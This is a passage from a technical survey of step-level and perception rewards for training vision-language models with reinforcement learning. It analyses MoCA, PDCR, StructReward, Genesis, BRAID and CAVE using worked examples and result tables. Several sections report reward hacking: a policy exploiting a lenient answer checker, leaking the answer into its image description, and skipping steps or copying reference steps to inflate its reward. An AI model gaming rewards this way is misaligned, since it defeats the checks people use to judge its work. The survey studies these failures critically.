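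Li and colleagues also counted language shortcuts, which they define as right answers with an inadequate description. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer from each description, and treated the description as inadequate if Gemini failed. The paper's printed averages show fewer shortcuts with the second reward, but they do not match the seven benchmark figures beside them. When the averages are recalculated from those figures, the rate falls from 9.1% to 8.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and stays at 8.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model's accuracy improved. Li and colleagues caution that some of the gains in mathematics may come from better use of language shortcuts.

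### MoCA: dividing the blame for a wrong answer

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (ICML 2026) introduces Modality-Aware Credit Assignment (MoCA). MoCA prompts the policy to alternate between tagged recognition blocks, where it reports what the image shows, and tagged thinking blocks, where it plans and draws conclusions. In step 4 of the chart question, the policy would read the first bar as 40 in a recognition block, then work out 15 in a thinking block.

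A separate text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then gets the question and all the recognition blocks. The perception reward R_P is 1 if it answers correctly and 0 otherwise. With R_O as the reward for the policy's own answer, the total is

R = R_O + λR_P,

where the team set λ to 0.3. The advantage A is this total minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Suppose the policy answers a question four times. All four descriptions pass the test, but only one answer is right. The rewards are 1.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, with an average of 0.55, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Since the descriptions were good enough, MoCA blames the thinking. It changes the advantage of the words in the recognition blocks to

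A + α|A|,

where α is a protection factor. With α = 0.8, these words get −0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.05, while the words in the thinking blocks keep the full −0.25. If both the answer and the description fail, MoCA blames the perception and changes the advantage of the recognition blocks to A − α|A|.

In the experiments, α was only 0.2 in both rules, so the protected words in this example would get −0.20. The next table also uses α = 0.2, for a group with one answer of each kind and an average reward of 0.65.

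| Answer | Description | Reward | Advantage of recognition blocks | Advantage of thinking blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Passes | 1.3 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Right | Fails | 1.0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Wrong | Passes | 0.3 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Wrong | Fails | 0 | −0.78 | −0.65 |

A right answer with an inadequate description still earns positive credit for that description, though less than it would with a good one.

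All the recognition blocks in an answer also get a single pass-or-fail verdict. The chart solution eventually reads the first bar as 40, so its description would probably pass, and the misread 45 would get the same credit as the correction. If the solution had stopped at 10, the whole description would fail, including the correct reading of the second bar.

The rules rely on a wrong answer having a negative advantage, which is not always true. If all four answers are wrong and only one description passes, the average reward is 0.075, and the response with that description has an advantage of +0.225. Training then reinforces the reasoning that led to its wrong answer.

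### What the perception reward added to MoCA

The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 questions and tested it on nine benchmarks, three of each kind. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Training | Fine visual detail | Documents and slides | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| Answer reward only | 77.4 | 42.3 | 53.5 |
| Both rewards, without protection or extra blame | 80.0 | 43.7 | 53.1 |
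| Full MoCA | 82.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |

The perception reward added 2.6 points on visual detail, and dividing the blame added another 2.6. The second gain is surprisingly large for a rule that changes the penalty on recognition blocks by only a fifth. Chance may account for part of it, since the published scores include no measure of variation between training runs. Neither change helped on the reasoning benchmarks, where the answer reward alone did as well as full MoCA. The team attributes this to the questions seldom needing complex perception.

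The quality of the answer reward also mattered. A language model checked final answers by following a fixed procedure, and it agreed with human labels on 91.9% of 273 difficult cases. When it was asked only whether two answers were equivalent, agreement was 79.1%, and the policy learned to exploit the checker during training.

To check the hidden-image test, three annotators read 979 descriptions, each with its question and reference answer, and judged whether the description contained enough information to deduce that answer. The text-only model agreed with their majority verdict 86.3% of the time. It passed 594 descriptions, of which the annotators found 44 (7%) insufficient, and failed 385, of which they found 90 (23%) sufficient. The annotators did not see the images, so they could not tell whether the descriptions were true.

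### PDCR: comparing perception steps with each other

*PDCR* does not test whether a description is sufficient. It rewards a step for making the policy more confident in the reference answer. If cₖ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives this answer after step k, the gain of the step is

gₖ = cₖ − cₖ₋₁.

This resembles the gain in a continuation estimate, but the method can calculate it without sampling continuations. Each step's return is its gain plus all later gains, which the method can discount. The method then rescales the returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

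For the chart question, suppose the policy's probability for 15 starts at 0.75 and follows the continuation estimates from there. Without discounting, and with this solution alone setting the scale, the scores are as follows:

| Step | Probability of 15 after the step | Gain | Return | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misreads the first bar | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2. Reads the second bar | 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.61 |
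| 3. Subtracts the misread number | 0.125 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 0.61 |
| 4. Corrects the misreading and answers | 1 | +2.08 | 2.08 | 1 |

The misreading gets the lowest score and the correction the highest, as they should. But the subtraction from a wrong number gets the same score as the correct reading of the second bar, because its return includes the reward for the later correction.

The method pools the steps of all the sampled answers to a question. Only about 31% of the steps in a labelled sample were perception steps, so the reasoning steps tend to set the scale when both kinds share one. For example, if reasoning returns run from −1 to 3 and perception returns from 0 to 1, rescaling them together to a range of 0 to 1 leaves the perception scores between 0.25 and 0.5. *PDCR* therefore rescales each kind separately, so the perception scores cover the whole range.

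The method sorts the steps by replacing the image with a blank white one and measuring how much less likely the policy becomes to write each step. A large drop marks a perception step, and an algorithm borrowed from image processing chooses the cut-off. The method's labels matched GPT-5's for 76.2% of the steps, although calling every step a reasoning step would match about 69%. The team acknowledges that some steps mix the two skills, as step 4 does, and that the method forces each into one group.

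The final advantage of a step is 0.7 times the usual GRPO advantage plus 0.3 times the rescaled score. Since that score is never negative, it cannot directly discourage a step. When every answer in a group is wrong, the GRPO part is zero, so training reinforces almost every step of the wrong answers to some degree. *PDCR* presents this extra signal as an improvement over plain GRPO.

The team trained on the Vision-SR1 questions and used the same seven benchmarks:

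| Starting model | GRPO | Confidence reward, shared scale | Separate scales, steps sorted at random | PDCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.5 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 58.5 | Not tested | 59.1 |

Using separate scales improves the confidence reward's results by 0.6 to 0.8 points, but sorting the steps at random removes most or all of that gain. PDCR improves on its own GRPO baseline by 1.6 points with the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 1.4 with the larger. The corresponding gains for Vision-SR1 were 1.7 and 1.5, so these results give little reason to prefer either method. PDCR uses a little over 1.5 times as much computation per training step as GRPO.

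### Whether the reasoning uses what the model sees

A model can describe an image correctly and then ignore the description. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Where to Look* that a perception reward does not prevent this. They split the training update into one part for the description and another for the reasoning that follows it. A perception reward affects only the first part, so the reasoning is still trained only on whether the final answer is right. They base this argument on the formulas and do not measure how often models ignore a correct description.

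An experiment in *Seeing with You* (2026) suggests the problem is real. Miao, Jia and colleagues trained one model as both an observer, which writes a caption, and a solver, which answers the question. When the solver received both the image and the caption from the start, it tended to ignore the caption. Hiding the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps forced it to use the caption, and average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 49.6%.

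The objection applies less to Vision-SR1, whose second pass makes the model reason from its description. MoCA addresses it only for wrong answers. When the answer is wrong but the description was good, MoCA penalises the thinking blocks more than the recognition blocks. If the policy ignores a good description and guesses correctly, both kinds of block get full credit.

Lu and colleagues address this by showing the policy complete solutions from a stronger model. For each question, they add one solution by Qwen2.5-VL-32B to four or seven of the policy's own, keeping it only if its answer is right. Training puts extra weight on words to which the policy assigns much lower probability than the larger model does. With 39,000 questions, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five benchmarks from 57.7 to 59.4 with GRPO, and from 58.2 to 60.7 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In a smaller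 GRPO experiment with 2,100 questions, the added solutions helped only with the extra weighting. Plain GRPO scored 57.2, adding the solutions without the weighting gave 57.0, and the full method reached 58.5.

The policy could have learned anything from the larger model, including better perception or better mathematics, so these gains don't show that it now makes better use of the images. In the published comparison, Perception-R1, which rewards perception directly, did about as well as Lu and colleagues' method, which was meant to overcome the limits of rewarding perception. On the four benchmarks with scores for both methods, Perception-R1 averages 57.3 after training on 1,400 questions, while Lu and colleagues' best version averages 56.6 with 2,100 questions and 58.0 with 39,000.

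### How a poor description can pass

The hidden-image test checks whether a description leads to the right answer, so a false description can pass. If the policy reads both bars in the chart 5 too high, as 45 and 60, the difference is still 15. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, instead uses a judge that compares each description with the image and a human-verified reference. The judge is instructed to ignore whether the description is enough to solve the puzzle. It would reject the misread bars, but it could accept an accurate description that omits the fact the question depends on.

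A useless caption can also pass by luck, just as a wrong step can get a positive continuation label. Miao and colleagues reduce this noise by having the solver answer eight times from each caption and using the share of right answers as the caption's reward. On four-option questions, a useless caption then scores about 0.25 and seldom gets the full reward.

Errors caused by prior knowledge are harder to average out. *MedQA-MM* (2026) examined six datasets of medical questions with images and found that models could partly solve many of the questions from the question text and answer options alone. If the answering model already knows the answer, every description passes the test. In Vision-SR1, this mostly wastes the question, because equal rewards provide no training signal. In MoCA, it can do harm, because the method treats a wrong answer based on a false description as a failure of reasoning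 and protects the description. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses a similar test, tells the answering model not to assume any visual details missing from the description. This may discourage guesses about the image, but the model can still use what it knows about the subject.

The policy can also write the answer into the description, which Miao and colleagues call a key failure. In one published MoCA solution, the question asks which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides, and one of the recognition blocks concludes that "AWS is the correct answer to the user's request". The text-only model only has to copy this. If the policy always wrote its answer into the description, R_P would equal R_O, and the total reward would be 1.3 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it would not measure perception separately.

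MoCA penalises recognition blocks that exceed a length limit, such as 800 tokens, but a short block can still leak the answer, which may be a single word. Miao and colleagues use another language model to look for leaked answers and give a caption no reward if it finds one. Leaks are hard to define for questions such as "What colour is the first bar?", where an accurate description has to contain the answer. The policy could instead describe the image before it sees the question. It then cannot work out the answer in advance, but it may leave out a detail that the question depends on.

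### How a good description can fail

The text-only model may have all the facts and still reason badly. The MoCA paper predicts that this will be rare because the model is strong and most questions are simple once the facts are known. But in its human check, 23% of the descriptions that failed were sufficient.

MoCA also argues that its protection rule makes it robust to these mistakes, but the rule protects only descriptions that pass. If the text-only model wrongly fails a good description and the policy's answer is also wrong, MoCA increases the penalty on the recognition blocks. The low value of α limits the damage, but the policy still learns to avoid a good description.

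Some images, such as mazes, are hard to put into words. The team responds that step-by-step reasoning has to turn the image into separate facts anyway, such as "the slope is positive", and that the description needs only the facts relevant to the question. Miao and colleagues are less confident, noting that a short caption may lose information such as layout, texture, fine spatial relations and geometric detail. After the first 40 training steps, they let their solver see the image again.

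Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that descriptions lose little information. They had four models describe images without seeing the question and then answer it from their own descriptions. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, accuracy was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than with the image, depending on the model. Across all pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy with the image accounted for 97% of the variance in accuracy with the description. But a model would also score similarly under both conditions on questions it can answer without the image, so the result does not prove that the descriptions contain everything the model saw.

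Yang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger perception reward helps most where perception is weakest. For each benchmark, they estimated how many of a model's errors better visual information would correct, then increased the weight of the perception reward in Vision-SR1. The gains were not consistently larger on benchmarks where perception caused more of the errors. They suggest that the reward affects the model's visual attention only indirectly, through the words it writes. When they added a training term that acts on attention directly, the average score of Vision-SR1 on Qwen3-VL-2B rose by another 2.1 points.

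## Comparing steps with a reference solution: StructReward, Genesis and stage-weighted rewards

The hidden-image tests in Vision-SR1 and MoCA need only a reference answer for each question. Many training sets also contain written solutions, and a reward can compare the policy's steps with those in the reference solution. For the chart question, the reference steps might be to read the bars as 40 and 55 and then subtract, and the policy would earn credit for each of these steps in its own solution. This method needs no sampled continuations and, in its simplest form, no model to judge the steps. But a problem can often be solved in more than one way, and a sound solution may match few of the reference steps.

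### StepGRPO: a small bonus for key steps

*R1-VL* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method of this kind, StepGRPO. GPT-4 extracts the key steps from each reference solution, which are the variables and equations that lead directly to the answer. The team shortens each step to a few words and adds equivalent wordings, so that "6/3 = 2" also matches "6 divided by 3 equals 2".

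If a response contains a share k of the key steps, its reward is

- 1 + 0.1k if the answer is right,
- 0.1k if the answer is wrong,
- 0 if it gives no answer.

A second reward adds 1 if the response describes the image, explains its approach, works through the steps and gives an answer, in that order. Despite its name, the method gives each response a single total reward, as PS-GRPO and ProcessThinker do.

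The team fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on written solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions with four H100 GPUs. The table combines two of their experiments on MathVista.

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.2 or 61.7 |
| Right answers only | 62.3 |
| Right answers and key steps | 62.4 |
| Order of the parts | 61.9 |
| Both StepGRPO rewards | 63.5 |

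The full method beat answer-only training by 1.2 points, but the key steps alone added only 0.1. The fine-tuned model's score differs by half a point between the two experiments, so none of these gaps is reliable. Zhang and colleagues report a larger lead in their main comparison, where StepGRPO averages 57.1 over eight benchmarks and GRPO averages 51.4. However, that GRPO baseline did not include the fine-tuning.

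### StructReward: matching results in order

*StructReward* builds its references from VisualPRM400K by picking one solution for each question and keeping the steps labelled correct. The policy must end every step with a boxed result. A program looks for each result in the reference, in order, comparing numbers within a tolerance, formulas after simplification, and short texts after standardising their form. Matches must follow the order of the reference, and each reference step can match only once.

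The process score P is the number of matched steps divided by the number of steps in the response. The total reward is

R = 0.10F + 0.25C + 0.75 × C × P × (1 + 0.15S),

where F is 1 if the format is valid, C is 1 if the answer is right, and S is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the answer given. A wrong answer therefore earns at most 0.10, however many steps match. A right answer earns between 0.35 and 1.21 if the format is valid.

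Every step of the chart solution with the misread bar would pass under VisualPRM's continuation labels. That solution could therefore serve as a reference, with the results 45, 55, 10 and 15, even though the team calls the reference steps validated. A response that correctly found 40, 55 and 15 would then match two steps out of three and earn 0.93, while a response that repeated the misreading would earn the full 1.21.

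Dividing by the length of the response prevents padding but rewards skipping steps. A response with the single step "the increase is 15" matches one step out of one and also earns 1.21. Fine-tuning on solutions of 3 to 12 steps makes such responses unlikely at first, but the formula does not discourage them later. The paper does not report how many steps the trained policy's responses contained.

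### Training examples with exactly one altered step

StructReward also trains the policy to find errors. A strong language model takes one of the policy's solutions with a right answer and rewrites exactly one step. A program checks that only one step differs materially and that the format is still valid. The policy then trains on three exercises for each pair of solutions: saying whether a solution contains an error, locating the altered step, and choosing the correct version. The strong model is not used in the reward.

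Changing a single step makes the inserted error's location clear, whereas a naturally wrong solution may contain several errors. But the original solution may also contain an error, because the method requires only that its answer be right. If the strong model altered the subtraction in the chart solution, the exercise would mark step 3 as the error and present the original solution, with its misread bar, as correct.

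Another set of exercises reuses the policy's ordinary responses. The policy judges whether a response has the right answer, or picks the correct response from a pair.

Training on 1,000 questions with eight responses each raised the original models' average on four benchmarks from 50.8 to 54.4 for Qwen3-VL-2B, from 60.3 to 64.4 for the 4B model and from 66.2 to 70.6 for the 8B model. The team did not train a version with an answer-only reward, so the results do not show what the step matching contributes.

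The ablations on the 4B model also don't isolate the effect of step matching. Removing the altered-step exercises lowered the average by 1.4 points, and removing the exercises on ordinary responses lowered it by 0.9. If these effects add up, they account for 2.3 of the 4.1 points, and the other 1.8 come from the initial fine-tuning, the answer and format rewards, and the step matching combined.

Calculating the reward requires no model, so it should take little compute. The team did not measure training time and makes no claim about speed.

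### A sound solution that earns less than a copied one

Suppose the reference solution for the chart question has five steps: the chart has 2 bars, the axis ends at 60, the first bar is 40, the second bar is 55, and 55 − 40 = 15. One response instead uses the gridlines, which are 5 apart. It finds that the second bar ends 3 gridlines above the first and multiplies 3 by 5. Another response repeats the first two reference steps and then guesses the answer.

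| Response | Results of its steps | Steps matched | StructReward total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridline solution | 5, 3, 15 | 1 of 3 | 0.64 |
| Copied opening and a guess | 2, 60, 15 | 3 of 3 | 1.21 |

The gridline solution is sound, but the guess doesn't use either bar's height. If the policy generated two responses of each kind, GRPO would give the gridline solutions an advantage of −1 and the guesses +1. With an answer-only reward, all four would have an advantage of 0. *StructReward* acknowledges that a valid alternative may receive incomplete credit and describes its reward as measuring agreement with the reference rather than correctness.

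StepGRPO would probably avoid rewarding the copied opening, because the number of bars and the end of the axis are not key steps. It would still give the gridline solution 1.0 to 1.1 less reward than a solution that read both bars. The equivalent wordings help a policy that phrases the same step differently, but not one that takes a different route.

### Genesis: a rubric that includes the reference

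*Genesis* (2026) creates new training questions by editing images. An image generator changes a picture so that the answer to its question changes, for example by removing one of the objects to be counted. A language model then writes a reference chain consisting of an overview of the scene, the important objects, reasoning about them and a conclusion.

During training, a judge model scores each response on three criteria between 0 and 1:

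- Logical validity is whether each step follows from the earlier ones.
- Completeness is how much of the reference chain the response covers, after the method aligns the two in order by similarity of meaning.
- Process consistency is whether neighbouring steps avoid contradictions and circular reasoning.

MMS-PRM generates its criteria for each step without a reference, while these three criteria are fixed and one of them depends on the reference. The total reward is a weighted sum of the answer, rubric and format scores, with the answer weighted most and the format least. The paper does not give the weights, but their order ensures that a correctly formatted right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

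The gridline solution fares better under the rubric than under StructReward. If the three criteria count equally and the judge finds no fault in the solution's logic, it scores (1 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.73, because it covers one of the five reference steps. The copied opening covers three steps, but its validity and consistency scores would have to total more than 1.6 out of 2 for it to do better. A competent judge should not give it that much, since its answer doesn't follow from the steps before it. A sound solution that follows the reference would still score 1.

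The judge, Qwen3-32B, processes only text, so it can check whether a step matches the image only by comparing the step with the reference chain. Removing the completeness criterion would avoid penalizing alternative solutions, but it would also remove the rubric's only check on perception.

The team compared the rubric with an answer-only reward at 32 billion parameters, using the same data and computing budget:

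| Benchmark | Original model | Answer-only training | Rubric training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroBench subquestions | 26.7 | 28.4 | 29.9 |
| MathVista | 82.9 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| MMMU | 68.2 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| EMMA | 38.1 | 45.2 | 46.5 |
| LogicVista | 63.5 | 66.2 | 68.5 |

Rubric training improved on the original model by an average of 7.0 points, but answer-only training on the same data improved on it by 6.1. The rubric helped most clearly on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning with images. The team did not test the three criteria separately, so the 0.9-point difference may not come from the comparison with the reference at all.

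*Genesis* also reports that fine-tuning on the reference chains before reinforcement learning hurt results on math-heavy benchmarks. The team attributes this to imitation keeping the policy from discovering other valid solutions. This is plausible, but the team did not count how many different solutions the policies found. The 32-billion-parameter version needed 48 GPUs, and the judge has to score every response.

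### Stage weights that change as the policy learns

*Policy-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Spatial Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yang and Chen, 2026) compares responses with references in three stages. Perception lists what the image shows, decomposition splits the question into smaller ones, and inference derives the answer. The paper's method, CALIPER, adjusts each stage's weight during training, on the grounds that the stage that most limits accuracy can change as the policy improves.

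The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash counts how many reference steps the response covers in each stage. It sees the text of both but not the image. Leaving aside a penalty of up to 10% for length, the reward is

0.60 × correctness + 0.25 × weighted coverage + 0.08 × physical plausibility,

where the last term checks matters such as units and magnitudes.

The method sets the stage weights using questions on which the policy gave both right and wrong answers. It subtracts the group's average from each response's coverage scores and from its correctness, then fits a regression that predicts correctness from coverage in the three stages. Suppose the coefficients are 0.10 for perception, −0.05 for decomposition and 0.40 for inference. The method replaces the negative coefficient with 0, adds 0.15 to all three and rescales them to sum to 1, giving targets of 0.26, 0.16 and 0.58. It then moves the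 current weights a fifth of the way towards these targets, so equal weights of 0.33 would become 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38.

In all three models tested, the weight shifted towards the inference stage, which ended with 0.58 to 0.69 of the total. Yang and Chen take this as a sign that inference is the most useful stage. But in their published examples, the reference text for inference ends with the answer, which a response with a wrong answer can hardly cover. The regression would therefore favour inference even if the rest of that stage made no difference, and part of the coverage reward would reward the right answer a second time.

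To isolate the effect of changing weights, they trained a control with the same judge and references but frozen stage weights. These are averages over eight benchmarks, with GRPO and two related training methods:

| Starting model | Training method | Answer reward only | Frozen weights | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | GRPO | 61.36 | 62.47 | 64.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | DAPO | 63.31 | 62.56 | 63.35 |
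| Qwen3-VL-4B | GSPO | 61.43 | 62.78 | 63.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 55.64 | 55.22 | 56.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 56.31 | 53.38 | 53.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GSPO | 55.46 | 52.75 | 54.67 |
| InternVL3-8B | GRPO | 59.53 | 60.96 | 62.55 |
| InternVL3-8B | DAPO | 61.34 | 61.09 | 62.48 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSPO | 59.97 | 60.44 | 60.58 |

Changing the weights beat freezing them in all nine comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points. Frozen weights did worse than the answer-only reward in five of the nine, and by 0.3 points on average, so covering the reference did not help by itself. Changing the weights gave an average gain of only 0.8 points over answer-only training. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answer-only reward won clearly under both DAPO and GSPO.

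Each average covers 1,600 questions, so a difference of 1.1 points is about 17 questions. A separate test of the settings also suggests caution. In a shorter training run, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 64.19 with the default settings and 61.53 without the regression estimate. Sampling four responses per question instead of eight lowered the score to 61.03, and a lower sampling temperature lowered it to 61.23. The defaults scored higher in all 30 comparisons, which covered ten such changes on three models. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or the default results somewhat overstate its performance. The nine wins in the table are better evidence because they include three training methods.

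Training used eight H200 GPUs. Each training step used 512 questions with eight responses to each, so even the shorter run of ten steps required about 41,000 calls to the judge.

The references are another weakness. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote them with the correct answer in view, and three members of the research group rated a sample of 100. They approved the perception part in 79% of their ratings, decomposition in 77% and inference in 74%. In one example, the question asks for the height of a fireplace near a television and stand that are 2.7 metres high together. The reference estimates by eye that the fireplace is 0.289 metres taller, which gives exactly the expected answer of 2.989. A note beside the estimate says that the image cannot support such precision, but it does not affect the reward. A policy would get more coverage by copying this number than by making an honest estimate.

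### How far the final answer protects other solutions

All four methods rely mainly on the final answer to limit the harm from an incomplete reference. The table shows the part of the reward that depends on the answer and on matching steps with the reference. It also includes StructReward's format reward, but omits *Genesis* because its weights are unknown.

| Method | Right answer, full match | Right answer, no match | Wrong answer, full match |
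|---|---|---|---|
| StepGRPO | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| StructReward | 1.21 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Yang and Chen | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

A right answer by an unfamiliar route always earns more than a wrong answer that follows the reference. But among right answers, giving matching a small weight does little to protect unfamiliar routes. If two right answers match the reference fully and two don't match it at all, their GRPO advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.10 or 0.86. On easy questions, where every response is right, the advantages can depend entirely on how well each response matches the reference.

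None of the four papers tests this directly. They report accuracy, which can rise even if the policy stops producing sound alternatives to the reference solution. A direct test would have people label correct solutions that reason differently from the reference, compare the rewards for these solutions with the rewards for correct solutions that follow it, and track how often the alternatives appear during training.

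Agreement with a reference solution can reflect a model's ability only loosely. The benchmark in *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) merges steps written by four models into one reference per question, with 11.6 steps on average, and scores responses by F1, which penalizes both unmatched and missing steps. GPT-5 scored 0.612 and the small open model Gemma3-4B scored 0.618, although GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly and Gemma3-4B only 29%. GPT-5 wrote about five steps per question, so it could not cover most of the reference.

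Barrios and Jin also use step matching as a reward, but a response with a wrong answer keeps only 30% of the credit for its steps. They report that this raised the F1 measure by 32% where adding the step and answer rewards failed. Since the training reward was a simpler version of the same measure, the increase does not show that the reasoning improved. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) compares steps by the similarity of their embeddings, which allows for different wording but still assumes a single reference.

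A more direct fix is to use several references. For *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), experts wrote solutions to 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems and added alternatives only if they differed substantially. They found a second solution for 72 problems and a third for 14. The benchmark compares each response with every reference and keeps the best score, so the gridline solution would get full credit if one of the references used gridlines.

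StructReward could compare steps with several reference solutions without new labelling, because VisualPRM400K contains several solutions to many of its questions. But more references would also add more false steps with positive labels, and a policy would need to match only one of them.

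## Rewarding intermediate images and image operations

The steps in all the chains so far were written text, but a model can also act on the image while it reasons. *S1-VL* (2026) calls this thinking with images and lists cropping, zooming, annotating and drawing auxiliary lines as typical operations. Some models also generate a new picture. For the chart question, a model might draw a line from the top of the first bar to the axis. If the line slopes and meets the axis at 45, the error is visible, whereas the sentence "the first bar is 45" doesn't show how the model got the number.

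These operations often determine whether the answer is right. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) found that in about 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on V\* with a zoom tool, the model had zoomed in on a region without the key evidence. Training on outcomes raised accuracy from 88.0% to 90.1%, but about 79% of the remaining errors were still of this kind.

### BRAID: one final reward for text and images

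In *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) start from BAGEL, an open 7-billion-parameter model that generates both text and images. Their method, BRAID, trains the model to alternate between text and images, with up to three images before the written answer. BRAID treats each block of text and each image as one turn, and gives every turn in a chain the same GRPO advantage, calculated from the final reward.

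Text turns use the ordinary GRPO update. An image turn needs a different one, because the model makes an image by removing noise in 20 steps, and the probability of the finished image is hard to calculate. BRAID instead converts the advantage A into a weight between 0 and 1,

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−A/v)),

where v sets how sharply the weight responds. Training moves the model towards images with a weight near 1 and away from images with a weight near 0.

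With only the final reward, training would discourage an accurate drawing if an arithmetic slip followed it. BRAID therefore adds a second reward for images. GPT-5.2 sees the question, the original images and the new image, and gives the new image a score from 1 to 10 on each of four criteria:

- The model chose a suitable operation and carried it out correctly.
- The image is faithful to the original and contains no invented content.
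- The image provides new, correct evidence for the answer.
- The image is unlikely to mislead.

### Why BRAID normalises each score before adding

For each criterion c, BRAID compares an image's score s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all images in the group. It adds the results to the advantage from the final answer:

A_image = A_answer + λ Σ (s_c − μ_c) / σ_c.

The table shows why the order matters, using four images and two criteria.

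| Image | Execution | Evidence | Scores added, then normalised | Scores normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | +0.82 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 6 | +1.15 | +2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −1.15 | −2 |
| D | 3 | 6 | −0.82 | 0 |

If BRAID added the scores before normalising them, the execution scores would almost entirely determine the ranking, because they vary by six points and the evidence scores by only one. Normalising first gives both criteria equal influence, even when the spread of the scores changes during training. It also prevents scores of up to 10 from outweighing a final reward on a smaller scale.

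The drawback is that one point of evidence now counts as much as six points of execution, although a judge could easily be wrong by one point.

Suppose image B appears in a chain with a wrong answer, so that A_answer is −1. With λ = 1, the image's advantage is −1 + 2 = +1. Training then reinforces the image and discourages the text around it, including the text that planned the image.

### What the image scores added

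Hu and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on 20,000 written-and-drawn solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 15,200 questions. These are average accuracies on seven benchmarks of spatial reasoning and perception:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| BAGEL | 59.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 62.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on text turns only | 62.1 |
| Text and image turns, final reward only | 62.7 |
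| Text and image turns, with image scores | 65.2 |

Training the image turns on the final reward alone adds 0.6 points, and scoring them adds another 2.5. Hu and colleagues conclude that the training matters more than the scores, because removing the training lowers performance by 3.1 points and removing the scores lowers it by 2.5. But the scores affect only image turns, so the text-only version, which leaves those turns untrained, loses the benefit of both.

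Other choices had effects of a similar size. Updating the model on larger batches lowered the average to 61.9, and doing reinforcement learning on questions that did not overlap with the fine-tuning data lowered it to 62.8. Repeated training runs would show how much of the 2.5 points is reliable.

One published example asks for the number plate of a police van. The versions without image scores or image training produced distorted or partly invented pictures but still chose the right option, OU68 EPD. The full version marked the plate correctly, transcribed it as "OU688EPO", and also chose the right option. The image scores can distinguish these reasoning chains, but they don't measure whether the model then read the plate correctly.

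### CAVE: three kinds of credit for a zoom

*CAVE* (Guo, Leng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to gather evidence from distant parts of an image with a zoom tool, in at most five rounds. An early zoom may reveal necessary evidence without yet making the answer clearer, so *CAVE* gives three kinds of credit.

*Belief update* is the rise in the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, much like the confidence gain in PDCR.

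*Evidence acquisition* uses short statements of what the model has to see, such as "the first bar reaches 40". If sⱼ is the average log-probability of statement j, the credit over K statements is

(1/K) Σ max(0, sⱼ after the step − sⱼ before it).

*Focus control* rewards a zoom of suitable size, but only if it made progress. The target size runs from 2% of the image when the model is sure of the answer to 30% when it is very unsure. If ρ is the zoomed share of the image, ρ̂ the target, b the belief credit and e the evidence credit, the focus credit is

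[1 − e^(−(max(0, b) + e))] × (1 − |ρ − ρ̂|),

where the e in the base of the power is the usual mathematical constant.

Suppose the model zooms in on the first bar of the chart. The log-probability rises by 0.2 for the right answer and by 0.6 for the statement about the first bar. It falls by 0.2 for the statement about the second bar, and this drop counts as zero. The zoom covers 6% of the image, and the target is 16%.

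| Credit | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief update | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Evidence acquisition | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Focus control | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.11 |

The size of the zoom has little effect on the focus credit, since any zoom covering 2% to 30% of the image keeps at least 72% of it. The credit therefore mostly rewards the same progress a second time.

Evidence credit rewards increases in a statement's likelihood but ignores decreases, so a statement that becomes more likely, then less likely, then more likely again earns credit twice. The bicycle rider similarly earned reward for each approach to the goal. CAVE limits this repeated credit by capping the number of rounds and multiplying the credits by 0.8 for each later round.

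Guo and colleagues describe their credits as action-level, but they add them all into one reward per chain, as ProcessThinker does. Useful and useless zooms in a chain therefore get equal credit.

### How much the three credits helped

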